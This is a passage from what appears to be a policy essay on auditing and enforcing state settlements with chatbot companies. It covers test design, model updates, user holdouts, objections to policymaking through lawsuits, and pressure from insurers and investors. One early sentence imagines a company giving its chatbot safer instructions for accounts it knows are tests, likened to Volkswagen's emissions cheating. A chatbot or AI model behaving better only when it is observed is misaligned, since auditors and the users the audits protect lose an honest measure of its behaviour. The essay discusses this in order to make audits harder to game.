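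The test conversations also have to resemble real ones, including long exchanges like Adam Raine's. An auditor should keep them secret, change them regularly, and use ordinary accounts that the company cannot identify. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests, and a chatbot company could similarly give its chatbot safer instructions for accounts it knows are tests.

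#### Models that change every few months

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, according to the Florida Attorney General. At that pace, an order that named a model could be obsolete before the auditor's first visit, and an annual audit like Meta's could miss several models. An order should apply to whatever model answers users in the state and require new tests each time the company changes that model.

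The tests will also become outdated, because conversations written for text chat may reveal little about a chatbot that talks aloud or acts on a user's behalf. Courts can modify an injunction when circumstances change, but that takes time. A consent judgment could keep the maximum failure rates fixed but let the state and the company update the tests each year, with the judge settling disagreements.

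#### Checking whether users are better off

A company could pass every test without reducing harm, as Matthew Lawrence feared would happen with the Meta settlement. Chapman and colleagues recommend independent user surveys and universal holdouts, in which a company keeps a randomly chosen group of users on a version without its new features and compares them with everyone else over time. A holdout could show whether a memory feature leads teenagers to spend more nights talking to a chatbot. It is a poor way to evaluate a crisis filter, because withholding protection from a random group of teenagers would be hard to justify.

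The same paper recommends that minors get, by default, a version of a chatbot that does not imitate a human. It leaves out staff training, a standard term in FTC orders, because nobody has shown that it improves product design. It also rejects measures that depend mainly on users' consent, because people who see too many prompts stop thinking about them.

Chapman and colleagues would also require a senior compliance officer and staff pay and performance goals that match the order's aims. An auditor can easily verify that these terms are in place, but their effect is harder to judge. For example, an auditor may struggle to tell whether a bonus plan that mentions safety affects a decision to launch.

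### Objections to government by settlement

Critics have long objected to states making policy through lawsuits. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who edited *Regulation through Litigation* (2002), argued that the tobacco settlement worked like a tax on cigarettes that no legislature had passed. A chatbot settlement could similarly impose age checks on millions of adults after private negotiations, without public hearings or a vote. OpenAI's preference for industry-wide rules is in line with this criticism, though it also serves the company's interests.

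Another concern is that some states hire private firms for a share of whatever they recover, which may make those firms care more about payments than about conduct terms. Three lawyers from the private firm Keller Postman are on Florida's complaint, although states can also pay outside lawyers in other ways.

A judge's approval is only a limited check on a settlement. Judges usually ask whether a settlement is lawful and reasonable, not whether it is the best available policy, and they hear mainly from two parties who both want it approved. In the Meta case, the judge approved the settlement on the day the parties reached it.

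The objection is strongest when a settlement affects people who had no part in the case, such as adults who must prove their age, and weak when a company merely agrees to keep its own promises. States can also point out that legislators can still replace a settlement's terms with a statute, and that Congress has had years to write rules for chatbots. Publishing a draft for comment before the judge signs it would answer some of the criticism without giving up the speed of a settlement.

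### How one company's order reaches others

An order binds the company that is sued, but it can also change what other companies do. States can design a settlement to have this effect, as they did when they tied part of Meta's payments and the strictness of its limits to what its rivals do. A chatbot settlement could delay part of the company's payment until other large providers accept similar crisis tests.

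Such a clause would cover less of the chatbot market than it does of the social media market. Many chatbots are small apps built on rented models, and some models run on users' own computers. A settlement could require a model provider to put the same safeguards in its contracts with these apps, but it could not affect models that people have already downloaded.

Other states can reuse the terms of an order, much as Texas's petition reuses passages from Florida's complaint. Once a company has built an age check for Florida, it can hardly tell a Texas judge that building one is impossible, and it may find it cheaper to use the same system everywhere. Families suing a different company could cite that system as evidence that a safer design is feasible, even if the settlement sets no standard of care.

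Insurers could make safeguards more common by charging less to companies that test their chatbots, or by refusing to cover those that don't. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk altogether. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Private lawsuits are also more likely than state penalties to affect companies through their insurance. California, for instance, bars insurers from covering penalties that its attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law.

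Investors may apply pressure too. Federal securities rules require public companies to disclose their main risks and any material lawsuits, including ones they know a government is planning. An order against OpenAI would lead lawyers at Google and Meta to ask whether their own chatbots have the same feature. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that investors could sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over a warning that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had allegedly already happened. A company that knows its crisis filter is failing would therefore be unwise to tell investors only that it might fail. But it could satisfy securities law by disclosing the problem accurately, without fixing the filter.
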